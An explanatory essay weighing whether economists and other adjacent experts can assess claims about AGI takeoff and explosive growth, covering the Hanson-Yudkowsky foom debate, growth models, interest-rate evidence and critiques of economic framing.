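# Can economists and other neighbouring experts judge claims about artificial general intelligence?

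## What a claim about AGI takeoff contains, and which experts it calls on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the work humans can do. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive, and a few think it already has. They disagree just as much about what would follow. Some expect AI to far surpass human ability and economic growth to speed up tenfold, while others expect the effect on growth to look modest for decades. Growth economists and AI researchers both speak with authority on these questions but often contradict each other, so people outside both professions have to decide whom to believe.

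*The Great Inflection?*, a debate between the economist Matt Clancy and the AI research scientist Tamay Besiroglu, is a clear example. It is based on exchanges from the spring of 2023. Both assumed, for the sake of argument, that AI could do most or all of the tasks people do now. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the annual rate of the past century, for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance of it at 65%, and Clancy at 10% to 20%, depending on his mood. Besiroglu described the wider gap between the two fields in a later talk, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* (2025). He said that economists expect growth of around 2% a year more or less forever, while many top AI researchers expect Dyson spheres (hypothetical structures that capture the energy of a whole star) before long.

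Some people conclude that economists are well placed to judge claims about AGI, some that training in economics misleads here, and some that no single discipline is expert on the question. This disagreement is hard to settle partly because a claim about AGI usually contains several claims, and someone who knows a great deal about one may know very little about another.

### The terms

Definitions of AGI vary, and the differences matter for the economics. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task a human can. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed economists, AI professionals and skilled forecasters, defines it as systems that outperform the vast majority of current workers, especially white-collar workers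 whose jobs are not very physical. An economist who takes "AGI" to mean software for desk work will expect little change on building sites and in kitchens, while someone who also includes capable robots will expect those workplaces to change too. The two may disagree about growth simply because they define AGI differently.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or in which its effects on growth accelerate sharply, and either could happen without the other. The related term "intelligence explosion" has at least two meanings in the current literature. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it for AI progress that fits years of advances into months or less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve it for the mathematical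 case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the milder case, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or computing power from outside.

Explosive growth is economic growth about ten times faster than in recent history, and most authors set the threshold at 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, also require world output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. At an annual growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. That is about 28 years at 2.5%, the median forecast for US growth in each of Karger and colleagues' groups, and about 2.6 years at 30%. Over a decade, output is multiplied by 1.28 at 2.5% a year and by almost 14 at 30%.

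Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. It measures how well an economy turns inputs into output. In a common textbook form, Y = A × L^α × K^(1−α), where Y is output, L labour, K capital and A is TFP. If labour and capital both rise by 1% and output rises by 3%, TFP accounts for the remaining 2%. Readers who compare forecasts need to check which measure each one uses. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists a single OECD forecast for the United States that comes to 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year when expressed as TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 points when expressed as output per worker or hour.

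### Five links

Karger and colleagues call forecasts of AI's economic effects "joint forecasts" because each combines a view about what AI will be able to do with a view about how it will spread. A typical takeoff claim divides further, into five links.

| Link | What has to be true | Who knows most about it | What they have to borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | AGI exists by a given date | People who build, test or forecast AI systems | An agreed list of the work that counts |
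| Research | AI then speeds up AI research | Economists of innovation, together with AI company staff | Each other's knowledge: the models from one side, the data from the other |
| Output | The capability raises output | Growth economists | The range of tasks AI can do, and when |
| Diffusion | Firms and public bodies adopt it widely | Economic historians and economists who study adoption | The cost and reliability of the systems |
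| Response | Governments and rivals react in ways that permit the rest | Political scientists, lawyers, scholars of international relations | The size and speed of the shock |

On when AGI will arrive, Karger and colleagues point to benchmarking, in which computer scientists build tests of what AI can do, and to capability forecasting, in which researchers collect dated predictions. AI specialists, whose expertise is in building or evaluating AI systems, know present systems best, but AGI is still hypothetical. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom to argue that close knowledge of today's technology cannot settle what AGI would be like. Forecast dates have also changed quickly. According to O'Neill and colleagues, the median date for the first "general AI system" on the forecasting platform Metaculus moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April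 2026. A thirty-year shift in about six years is a good reason to prefer recent forecasts and a fair reason not to rely heavily on any of them.

Whether AI research would then feed on itself resembles a problem that growth economists have studied for decades: do ideas become harder to find faster than the effort to find them grows? Cunningham and colleagues begin with a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones and add AI to it. Their measure of technology is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given ability. Suppose it goes up by 1%. Let *a* be the direct percentage effect on the pace of further improvements, which may be small because the easy ones have gone. Let *c* be the percentage effect on AI capabilities, and *b* the percentage effect that a 1% rise in capabilities has on the pace of improvement. Progress accelerates on its own when

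a + b × c > 1.

In traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, the sum consists only of *a*, which is well below 1. AI adds the product *b* × *c*, because better algorithms make more capable models, which help to find better algorithms. The authors roughly estimate that the sum passes 1 if one more unit of capability, on an index maintained by the research group Epoch AI, raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at around 9% since the launch of coding agents, and think it is rising.

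The economics here is fairly standard, but the numbers it needs are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the laboratories, how companies divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The companies hold that information, so an outside economist can write down the condition but can't check it properly. The author list of Chan and colleagues suggests how many fields the problem touches. It includes computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, legal and policy scholars, staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the economist Anton Korinek, who has posts at both a university and Anthropic. They consider a future point at which AI does all AI research. Historical estimates of the returns to research effort would then imply a tenfold faster pace within about a year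 and a half, if those returns held up and no bottleneck appeared. A bottleneck is a task or input that cannot expand with the rest and so limits the total. Computing power for experiments might be one, and so might training runs that take months, though Chan and colleagues concede that direct evidence for the latter is lacking.

Growth economists specialise in output, yet their estimates of AI's effect on it differ enormously. In Cunningham's list, Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate, has AI adding 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth, while Korinek and Donghyun Suh have a scenario in which the economy grows at about 18% a year. The arithmetic is sound in both cases, and much of the gap comes from the assumptions. Acemoglu takes about 20% of US tasks as exposed to AI, which is a judgement about capability. He then assumes that firms can profitably automate 23% of those within ten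 years, which is a judgement about adoption. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks. He applies an average saving of 27% on labour costs, which are only part of the cost of a task, and gets a rise in TFP of at most 0.71% over the decade. Korinek and Suh assume that machines can do every task within twenty years. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys earlier work on growth and traces the range of estimates to assumptions of this kind, about task coverage, diffusion and whether AI speeds up innovation.

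Karger and colleagues asked the same people how likely AI progress was and what it would do to the economy. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, and disagreement about long-run outcomes came mostly from different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI. O'Neill and colleagues, by contrast, say that the forecasts diverge largely because AI researchers expect AGI and most economists do not. Clancy and Besiroglu fit the pattern Karger and colleagues found. Their figures are conditional forecasts, which predict an outcome assuming that some other event has happened. Besiroglu thought AI of the kind they were discussing was about 80% likely this century. Multiplying that by his 65% gives 52%, close to the "about even" odds in his review with Ege Erdil. Using Clancy's 10% to 20% instead, with the same 80% chance of AI, gives 8% to 16%.

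Diffusion, the spread of a technology from first working version to wide use, took 40 years for electrification and 20 for computerisation, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). In the article's medical example, AI may read scans more accurately than most radiologists, but a hospital that wants to use it still faces device regulation, malpractice liability and insurers' payment codes. For such reasons Conversable Economist (2026), summarising a paper by Jones, expects the effect on total growth to look modest for years, even a couple of decades, however fast AI advances. History is a weaker guide if AI can do some of the work of its own adoption, such as compliance paperwork, which electric motors could not do. A historian would need an AI specialist's help to judge whether it can.

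How institutions and rivals respond could stop a takeoff or speed it up. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation might prevent explosive growth, but think this would generally take lasting global coordination. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive military one, and that rivals who foresee this might strike first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also considers a more peaceful possibility, in which growth eases tensions and AGI helps to monitor arms control agreements. That paper relies on a survey of AI authors for the pace of technical change and on work in economics for the effects on growth. Reactions can also change when AGI arrives. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

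### Facts, models and habits of judgement

A growth economist who speaks about AGI is an adjacent expert, someone with established expertise in a field other than AI that bears on the question. Adjacent experts may bring facts, models and habits of judgement from their own field. Each of these can be reliable or unreliable when applied to AGI, independently of the others.

Facts are the easiest part of a claim to check. Clancy points out that US growth has stayed near 2% a year for more than a century, through electricity and computers, and this is true whoever says it. But facts about AI become outdated quickly. O'Neill and colleagues observe that the low growth estimates account only for the capabilities of recent models such as GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

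A model specifies how quantities depend on one another. Jones's 1995 model seems to apply to AI research, since Cunningham and colleagues could use it there once they had added the new loop. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, is less sure that a recent model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, fitted to more than forty years of data, will hold for AI. The model treats the process that generates ideas as fixed, and AI might change that process by helping scientists to find and recombine earlier work. Clancy, who sides with the cautious economists, similarly worries that simplifications in growth models that are harmless in ordinary conditions may be seriously misleading far outside them.

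Habits of judgement affect how experts assess a claim before they apply any model. One habit is to look for a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the case in hand. Economists in Karger and colleagues' survey did this when they cited historical base rates and adoption lags for their near-trend forecasts. Another is to take a premise literally, and good training may not help with that. Tom Cunningham, the economist who compiled the list of forecasts, had worked on the economics of AI for two years when he admitted in a blog post, Cunningham (2026), that he had not really taken AGI literally until recently. Once he did, he thought that it might happen and that things would then "go bananas". AI specialists have habits too. Fisher and Severini report that Hinton attributed the split between technological optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his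 own fears to being "mildly depressed".

### One sentence taken apart

Suppose someone says: "AGI by 2030 will double the economy every year."

An AI specialist or a capability forecaster can assess the date, "by 2030". The Metaculus median is 2032, so the speaker's date is slightly earlier than the typical forecast there. An economist has no special expertise on the date. Before anyone assesses it, the speaker should say whether "AGI" includes physical work.

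A growth economist can quickly check "double the economy every year". It means growth of 100% a year, more than three times the usual threshold for explosive growth, and ten years of it would multiply output by 1,024. Theory does not rule it out. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a review by Phil Trammell and Korinek that covers models in which growth rates rise without bound. But the growth forecasts in Cunningham's list all fall far short of annual doubling. In Korinek and Suh's faster scenario, with full automation in five years, output doubles every four years. Epoch AI's model reaches about 30% a year, and Erdil, its lead author, says he does not expect that for the United States over the next decade. In a growth model from the research organisation RAND, embracing AI agents could raise growth by 3.8 percentage points. All of these forecasts could be wrong, but anyone who predicts annual doubling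 ought to be able to name a model that produces it and defend the model's inputs.

The rest of the claim is in the word "will", which assumes that power grids, factories and hospitals would change fast enough and that governments would let them. A historian of technology can examine the first assumption, and a political scientist the second. The sentence also leaves out AI research, although the speaker probably relies on AI improving itself to get from human-level systems to growth on that scale. Checking that step takes both an economist's model and a company's data. The probabilities of the five links multiply, so someone who thinks each is 70% likely, given the ones before it, should put the whole chain at about 17%.

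## The view that economists are well placed

The case for listening to economists about AGI is that a takeoff would be a sudden rise in what an economy can do. Economists have spent decades studying such rises and discarding explanations that failed, though few claim to know when AGI will arrive. The economist Robin Hanson made this argument in 2008, against an opponent who thought the economists' evidence came from a world too different from one with AGI.

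### The AI-Foom debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued, from late 2008, over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, or "foom". Hanson taught economics at George Mason University, but he had also trained in physics and philosophy and worked for nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky was an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the book.

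Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed most about whether a single AI might suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of this at under 1% and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to displacing anyone. Hanson thought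 this was because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He asked why a small AI project should fare differently.

Hanson based the example on a rule he called "test near, apply far". An abstraction, in his sense, leaves out some details to bring out others. To work out how hard a hammer strikes, for instance, one needs its length and the mass of its head but not its colour. New abstractions are very easy to invent, so Hanson wanted people to try them first on familiar cases, where mistakes show up, and only then on remote ones such as AGI. He thought the concepts of growth economics had passed this test, because thousands of researchers had used them on many different economies. Yudkowsky, by contrast, relied on concepts of optimisation and recursion that he had largely worked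 out for himself.

Growth economists also know of many feedback loops. Better transport widens markets, wider markets allow more specialisation, and some of the specialists then improve transport. Hanson pointed out that dozens of factors usually change together, with several such loops among them, but that diminishing returns counteract the loops and overall growth has nearly always been steady and exponential. Someone who models only two factors that speed each other up can easily predict explosive growth. Start-ups do something similar when they forecast slow sales followed by a sudden leap, and investors have learned to be wary of such forecasts.

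Yudkowsky replied that all of this evidence came from a world of "human neurons running at the same speed". Human engineers produced Moore's Law, for example, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and its pace presumably depends partly on how fast they think. He saw no reason to expect that pace to continue if minds running a million times faster took over the engineering.

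Yudkowsky used a bond to illustrate the difference between steady and compounding growth. An investor who spends the interest collects $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three, so the total follows y = m × t. If the investor reinvests it, growth is proportional to what has already accumulated, dy/dt = m × y, and the total rises exponentially. In human history, people have used existing knowledge to produce more, but the brains doing the work have stayed roughly constant. An AI that rewrote its own algorithms would also improve the researcher, so each improvement could help it make the next. Yudkowsky expected such a process either to fizzle out or to explode, since a smooth path in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. One of his examples of fizzling was a program that optimises other programs, which can speed itself up once, perhaps by 50%, but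 then cannot improve further.

Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to a real test when Yudkowsky asked what would have happened to Moore's Law if computers had been able to run human-level researchers from 1970. Hanson offered his own growth model, which included machine workers. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had treated Moore's Law as given and included no minds faster than human ones. Hanson answered that economists normally use a single quantity of labour, which already combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and their speed of thought. Yudkowsky did not think these were interchangeable, because a hundred times as many researchers do not achieve what the original group would in a hundred times as many years. Hanson then accepted that a model might reasonably treat speed separately in the research sector.

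That was a significant concession, because the well-tested model needed a new part at the point in dispute. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has since used objections of this kind to build a broader case against economic training. But Yudkowsky himself said that he could predict a speed-up but not how large it would be, and progress could be faster than now and still fall far short of one machine overtaking the world. He also listed flaws in the human brain, but, as Hanson remarked, he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

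Yudkowsky later complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its favourite reference class. Hanson, in *Foom Debate, Again*, denied that he believed in one true analogy. He used history as a weak starting point. He argued that many dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, but overall growth had jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. An AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be one more factor, so he wanted a specific reason to think it would cause a fourth jump. This is a fair demand, but it settles less than it seems to, because someone could have made the same demand about farming the year before it began.

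### An economist's radical forecast

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he last revised in 2000, Hanson fitted a series of growth modes to estimates of world output over two million years. In each mode, output doubles at a regular interval until a much faster mode replaces it. This method does not imply that growth will stay near 2%.

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up on the mode before |
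|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 144 times |
| A next mode, if the jump is of similar size | 9 to 16 days | 144 to 246 times |

The figure for industry is the doubling time that Hanson's model approaches. The present world economy, which he treats as still a mixture of farming and industry, doubles more slowly. The last row is 6.3 years divided by each of the two earlier speed-ups. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted during the debate, Hanson gave a slightly wider range, a week to a month, and expected the change of mode to take a few years at most. He thought another transition was perhaps already overdue and would be substantially overdue in a century.

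An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, far above the 30% threshold for explosive growth. One of the wildest forecasts came from an economist extrapolating economic history, so anyone who cites economists as a counterweight to such forecasts has to account for it.

The evidence for it is thin, as Hanson knew. Two speed-ups are a weak basis for predicting another, and estimates of output among Stone Age hunters involve a lot of guesswork. He gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. The pattern also doesn't show what would cause the next jump. Hanson's candidate was the emulation of human brains on computers, which he expected to arrive before hand-written AI.

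The word "foom" combines two claims that the growth modes help separate. The first is that growth could become extremely fast, and Hanson's view on this was nearly as radical as Yudkowsky's. The second is that the gains would stay with a single machine or project. Hanson doubted this because each of the three transitions had spread its gains more equally than the one before, which he attributed to better ways of sharing innovations. Yudkowsky replied that AI systems of different designs would find it hard to share improvements to their own minds, and that biological humans could hardly use those improvements at all. Economists' knowledge of how innovations spread is relevant to this dispute, but so is the technical question of how easily one AI system can learn from another.

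### Scepticism and the demand for models

In an early discussion on the internet forum LessWrong, a commenter who was evidently Hanson, since another participant greeted him as Robin, said that most of the fellow economists he had talked to were more sceptical than he was. He also cited a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence whose members doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. He thought it seemed biased to dismiss such people because they had not read enough of one group's writings or attended its events.

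Another participant thought that before giving weight to an economist's or philosopher's estimate of the danger, a curious person should check whether that expert had learned the basics of the skills AGI researchers were likely to use. A critic replied that this participant had already excluded the AGI researchers, so if he also excluded everyone who had not read a lot about AGI, the only judges left would be amateurs like him. The criticism was a good one, but the rule makes some sense even if it is self-serving. As a third commenter roughly said, an economist who believes that AI cannot do something it already does is a poor judge of what it will do next.

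In perhaps the most useful contribution, someone asked whether the sceptical economists doubted that advanced AI would arrive, that very rapid growth would follow, or that the gains would be local. Training in economics is of little help in judging whether advanced AI will arrive, and doubts about whether the gains would be local are not evidence against its arrival or rapid growth.

In *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson again called for tested concepts and said their absence was his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. He had already told Yudkowsky during the 2008 debate that earlier accounts of a fast takeoff were "pretty hand-wavy" by the standards of growth economics. When Yudkowsky claimed that natural selection had met no diminishing returns on the way to human brains, Hanson suggested that Yudkowsky could publish the result if he added more analysis.

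Tyler Cowen, an economist at the same university, made the demand more sharply. On the podcast EconTalk in 2023, he said that people worried about climate change or a pandemic can point to models, which others can dislike, adjust or test against data. As far as he could find, nobody had produced a model showing how AI would end the world. He has urged people who fear this to write down their models and submit them to peer review.

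Yudkowsky had given one answer fifteen years earlier. He thought that a real takeoff would include sudden jumps, bottlenecks, windfalls of computing power and new insights, and that a self-improving system would amplify even small irregularities among them. He therefore believed that no equation would predict its course, and he made only qualitative forecasts. This is a persuasive reason to distrust forecasts that give dates, but a weaker reason to have no model at all, because a model can also state the conditions under which something happens. Cunningham and colleagues' inequality states the conditions for self-sustaining AI progress, so critics can see which numbers to dispute. However, it covers the acceleration of research, and Cowen was asking about catastrophe.

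### What interest rates imply

Economists have one method that asks nothing of their own knowledge of AI. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish looked at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, to see whether investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or more. They start from a standard relation:

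r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the rate at which people expect their consumption to grow. The term ρ measures impatience, the preference for having something now rather than later. The term θ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. When θ is 1, a person who is 1% richer values an extra dollar 1% less.

With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, the real rate is 3% if expected growth is 2%, and 31% if expected growth is 30%. People who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so it takes a high interest rate to persuade them to save. Fear of extinction also raises rates, because there is no point in saving for a future one does not expect to see. If investors widely held either belief, long-term rates should rise well before any AGI exists. For example, if they were sure that 30% growth would begin in twenty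 years, the rate on a thirty-year loan would be roughly the average of twenty years at 3% and ten at 31%, or about 12%.

Long-term real rates were in the low single digits when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument in 2023. They concluded that market prices did not reflect a high probability of transformative AI, whether benign or disastrous, in the next thirty years.

In *Basil Halperin*, an interview with the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, Halperin explained why he trusts prices. He called the calculating power of financial markets one of humanity's most powerful supercomputers. Traders who spot a wrong price can profit from it, so prices come to reflect knowledge scattered across the economy. Forecasters on sites such as Metaculus have no money at stake and less reason to keep their predictions up to date. Halperin had looked for a proper long-term betting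 market on advanced AI and found almost nothing. The best he could name was a contract on whether a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2030.

The argument had persuaded Benzell, but Fradkin still had reservations. Bond prices can reflect only what traders know, and traders may not have considered AGI at all. Even Cunningham needed two years to take it literally, and pension fund managers may need longer. In principle, a few well-informed investors could correct the price, but they would have to bet against government bonds for years, and their winnings would be of little use by the time they arrived because everyone would be either rich or dead. They could instead borrow cheaply and spend the money now, but few people can borrow enough to move such a large market.

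Another difficulty is that g stands for the growth savers expect in their own consumption. If the gains from AGI went to a small group of owners, most savers might expect little growth. Workers who feared for their wages might even save more, which would push interest rates down.

Low real interest rates are also good evidence that investors as a group do not regard AGI as imminent and nearly certain, but they reveal little about whether investors give it a one-in-ten chance. Suppose investors put 10% on growth of 30% and 90% on growth of 2%. Average expected growth is then 4.8%, and the formula gives a real rate of 5.8%. A fuller calculation on the same assumptions gives about 5.3%, because a dollar is worth less in the outcome where everybody is rich. That is 2.3 points above the rate with no AGI in prospect. If the 30% growth is twenty years off, the effect on a thirty-year rate falls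 to less than a point, which changes in government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi instead measured how American bond yields moved around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell, on inflation-protected and corporate bonds as well as ordinary government debt, and they stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, this means that investors lowered their expectations of growth or came to think extreme outcomes, whether extinction or vast abundance, were less likely. If each release had made investors think a takeoff was closer, yields should have risen. The result is suggestive at most, because the number of releases is small and an impressive model can still disappoint people who expected more, but it counts against the idea that markets were becoming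 convinced of a coming takeoff.

### Economists who accept the premise

None of this requires economists to doubt AGI, and some have begun to work on the assumption that it will come. In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main network of academic economists in the United States, held a conference at Stanford on transformative AI. Erik Brynjolfsson told the contributors to "suspend disbelief" and assume that the technology exists, as he, Agrawal and Korinek recount in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. One description he gave them was a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The editors take this to mean millions of systems that match or exceed the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than any human.

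The sixteen resulting analyses cover much more than growth rates. Pascual Restrepo finds that wages may converge on the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a person's work, and that labour's share of income would approach zero even if people kept some economic role. Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig ask whether AI could make central planning more efficient than markets, which would overturn one of the best-known arguments in economics. Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet show how AI that passes on information too well could leave people with little reason to produce new information. These results depend on models of wages, markets and incentives, so an AI specialist would be unlikely to reach them alone.

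These economists still differ over how much intelligence can achieve by itself. Ben Jones (not Charles Jones, who developed the 1995 growth model) argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the pace of innovation even if intelligence were unlimited. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb expect companies to waste much of the new intelligence at first, because managers have designed most work so that nobody needs to solve unusual problems. Neither argument depends on AI remaining weak, so both are harder to dismiss than a forecast based on last year's models.

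The volume shows that prominent economists now consider the premise worth their time, but it is weaker evidence that they believe it. In the introduction, Agrawal and colleagues refer to a "non-zero probability scenario", and the contributors had agreed to an assignment that fixed the AI's capability in advance.

Economists who take AGI seriously can also disagree about when to act. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that people should wait to act on most problems until they appear in a substantial form, though he allowed for exceptions. Joel Becker, a former economist who now studies AI capabilities, thinks AGI is such an exception. His 2026 appeal to the profession, *Economists, mobilize*, borrows its central argument from his colleague Cunningham. The argument is that there is a more than 10% chance that AI will outperform people on virtually all non-physical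 tasks within ten years. Because this would be an unprecedented shock to society, Becker argues, economists should treat it as urgently as they would the Second World War or COVID. Low interest rates do not seriously weaken this argument, because it needs only a 10% chance, which they cannot rule out.

Becker wants economists to find out when AI will be able to sharply speed up AI research, how soon superintelligence might follow, and what governments should do about it. He calls studies of how people used last year's AI "very much not first-order". He would rather see randomised trials of AI on real technical work, surveys that follow the same workers over time, and theory that explains what a measured speed-up in AI research implies. He also asks economists to work out which data from the leading AI companies would be most informative.

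He is scathing about how few academic economists have taken this up. Several of the most influential people applying economics to AI have left universities or never joined them, and he says that tenured professors in leading departments agree with him in private. His confidence in the profession therefore rests on its methods and hardly at all on its prevailing opinions. He argues that the field is so shallow "economists could make frontier contributions fast". He tells economists who say they have nothing to offer that he is a former economist already working on these questions, that his work leaves a lot to be desired, and that they could surely improve on it.

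## The view that training in economics misleads

Yudkowsky objected to the evidence economists relied on, which came from a world of human-speed minds, but Steven Byrnes objects to economics training itself. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025), he claims that people who have seen films about robots often grasp what AGI would mean, then lose sight of it when they take economics courses. He thinks textbook concepts are excellent for most purposes but fail when applied to AGI. He later admitted that he might have overdone the sass, and said he would write "worse" instead of "dumber" next time.

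He uses "AGI" to mean a combination of chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots that can do by itself what ambitious adults do. It could, for example, found and run companies, or learn to work an unfamiliar robot after a little practice. He stressed that no such system existed yet. He expects one in his lifetime, but his argument is about what would follow from AGI and doesn't depend on when it arrives.

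### Labour and capital

In the textbook formula for output, labour is the work people do, and capital is the equipment and buildings they use to do it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Anton Korinek said that labour has been the limiting factor since the Industrial Revolution. Economists also make assumptions about labour and capital that they rarely need to write down. They assume that workers make decisions, learn new jobs and start businesses, while machines do none of these things. They also assume that nobody can own workers or quickly produce more of them, and that once a factory has enough machines of one kind, another adds little.

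Byrnes thinks economists classify AGI as capital, alongside injection-moulding machines, because it isn't human. Yet it would learn and make decisions like a worker, while companies could manufacture it like a machine. He uses robotics to show how the classification misleads. Economists tend to assume that people will have to do a lot of research to develop good software for controlling robots. Byrnes thinks a real AGI would already be that software, because a human brain can learn to control a new remotely operated robot within hours, without anyone redesigning the brain.

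Economists can answer that the categories are looser than Byrnes suggests. One commenter on his post proposed treating AGI as human capital, the economists' term for skills and knowledge. Another pointed out that Tyler Cowen, whom Byrnes had picked as an example of the problem, had described AI as partly extra labour, partly extra capital and partly higher TFP. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) uses the standard vocabulary to model an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. In the model's long run, output is linear in computing power and labour, so adding computing power does not bring diminishing returns.

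Economics may still discourage others from departing from established models. An economics professor who welcomed Byrnes's post had already proposed replacing labour and capital with "hardware" and "software", which separate physical work from information processing, whether people or machines do it. He says that reviewers hate unfamiliar set-ups, and that small changes to established models are much easier to publish.

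### A market that does not settle

Economics students learn that markets tend towards equilibrium, a price at which buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer. Byrnes thinks the market for AGI could never settle at one, because AGI would be both a worker and a product. When a population grows, wages may dip at first, but people find new productive things to do and labour keeps its value. Economists call the contrary belief, that there is a fixed amount of work to do, the lump of labour fallacy. By contrast, when demand for a product grows, its price may rise at first, but manufacturers expand and learn to make it more cheaply, a pattern economists call an experience curve.

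In an earlier post, *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), he asks what would then happen to the price of the chips, electricity and robots. If AGI behaves like labour, the price should stay high, and if it behaves like a product, the price should fall. Suppose an AGI costs $1 an hour to run and does work worth $20. Manufacturers will rush to build more. With an ordinary product, each extra unit would be worth less, until the profit disappeared. But the extra AGIs would look for new things to do, so their work might still be worth about $20 an hour while mass production brought the cost down to 80 cents, giving manufacturers even more reason to build them. Byrnes concludes that supply and demand would keep increasing each other and that the world economy would grow by far more than 100% a year. Economists also firmly believe that economies don't grow that fast, and he thinks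 they cannot consistently hold all three beliefs about labour, products and growth.

He offers two precedents. Humanity grew from a few thousand individuals to 8 billion by finding ever more to do, though it could grow only as fast as people can have and raise children. A cyanobacterium, a microbe that lives on sunlight and common materials, is in effect a factory that can build another factory in a day.

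Some replies concern Byrnes's wording, including his use of "equilibrium". Supply and demand can balance at every moment while both grow, and economists routinely study equilibria of this kind. Byrnes agreed that he was using the word more broadly, for a process that comes to rest. Another commenter asked what he was measuring prices against, since a chip could be expensive relative to the value it produces and still cost a tiny fraction of a fast-growing economy.

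Scarcity is a more serious problem for Byrnes. If chips or electricity cannot expand as quickly as everything else, they limit growth. He answers that people or AGIs would redesign around any shortage, and that brains show human-level computing is possible with sugar, water and oxygen. That is a good argument against a permanent limit, but as the commenter replied, switching to another kind of computing would probably take many sequential steps. How long those steps take could determine whether growth is 30% or 300% a year.

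Other readers asked who would buy all the output. Byrnes replied that Jeff Bezos spends about $2 billion a year on his rocket company, and that an AI with money and a project, such as curing cancer, would create demand in the same way. His critic thought it mattered whose money was spent, because banks and bondholders would panic if every listed company announced that it was putting all its funds into rockets regardless of profit. Byrnes regarded much of this as a matter of accounting. He supposed that where slavery was legal, statisticians would have counted the food given to enslaved farm workers as a cost of production, like fuel for a tractor. If the law had then made the same people indentured servants, their food would have counted as final consumption, and GDP would have jumped even though they ate no better than before.

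### GDP, trade and force

GDP (gross domestic product) is the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces, and economists often use its growth as a rough measure of progress. Byrnes thinks the world could change beyond recognition every month while GDP growth stayed modest. If a new technology is very cheap, and regulation keeps the rest of the economy expensive, the technology adds little to GDP however much it changes people's lives.

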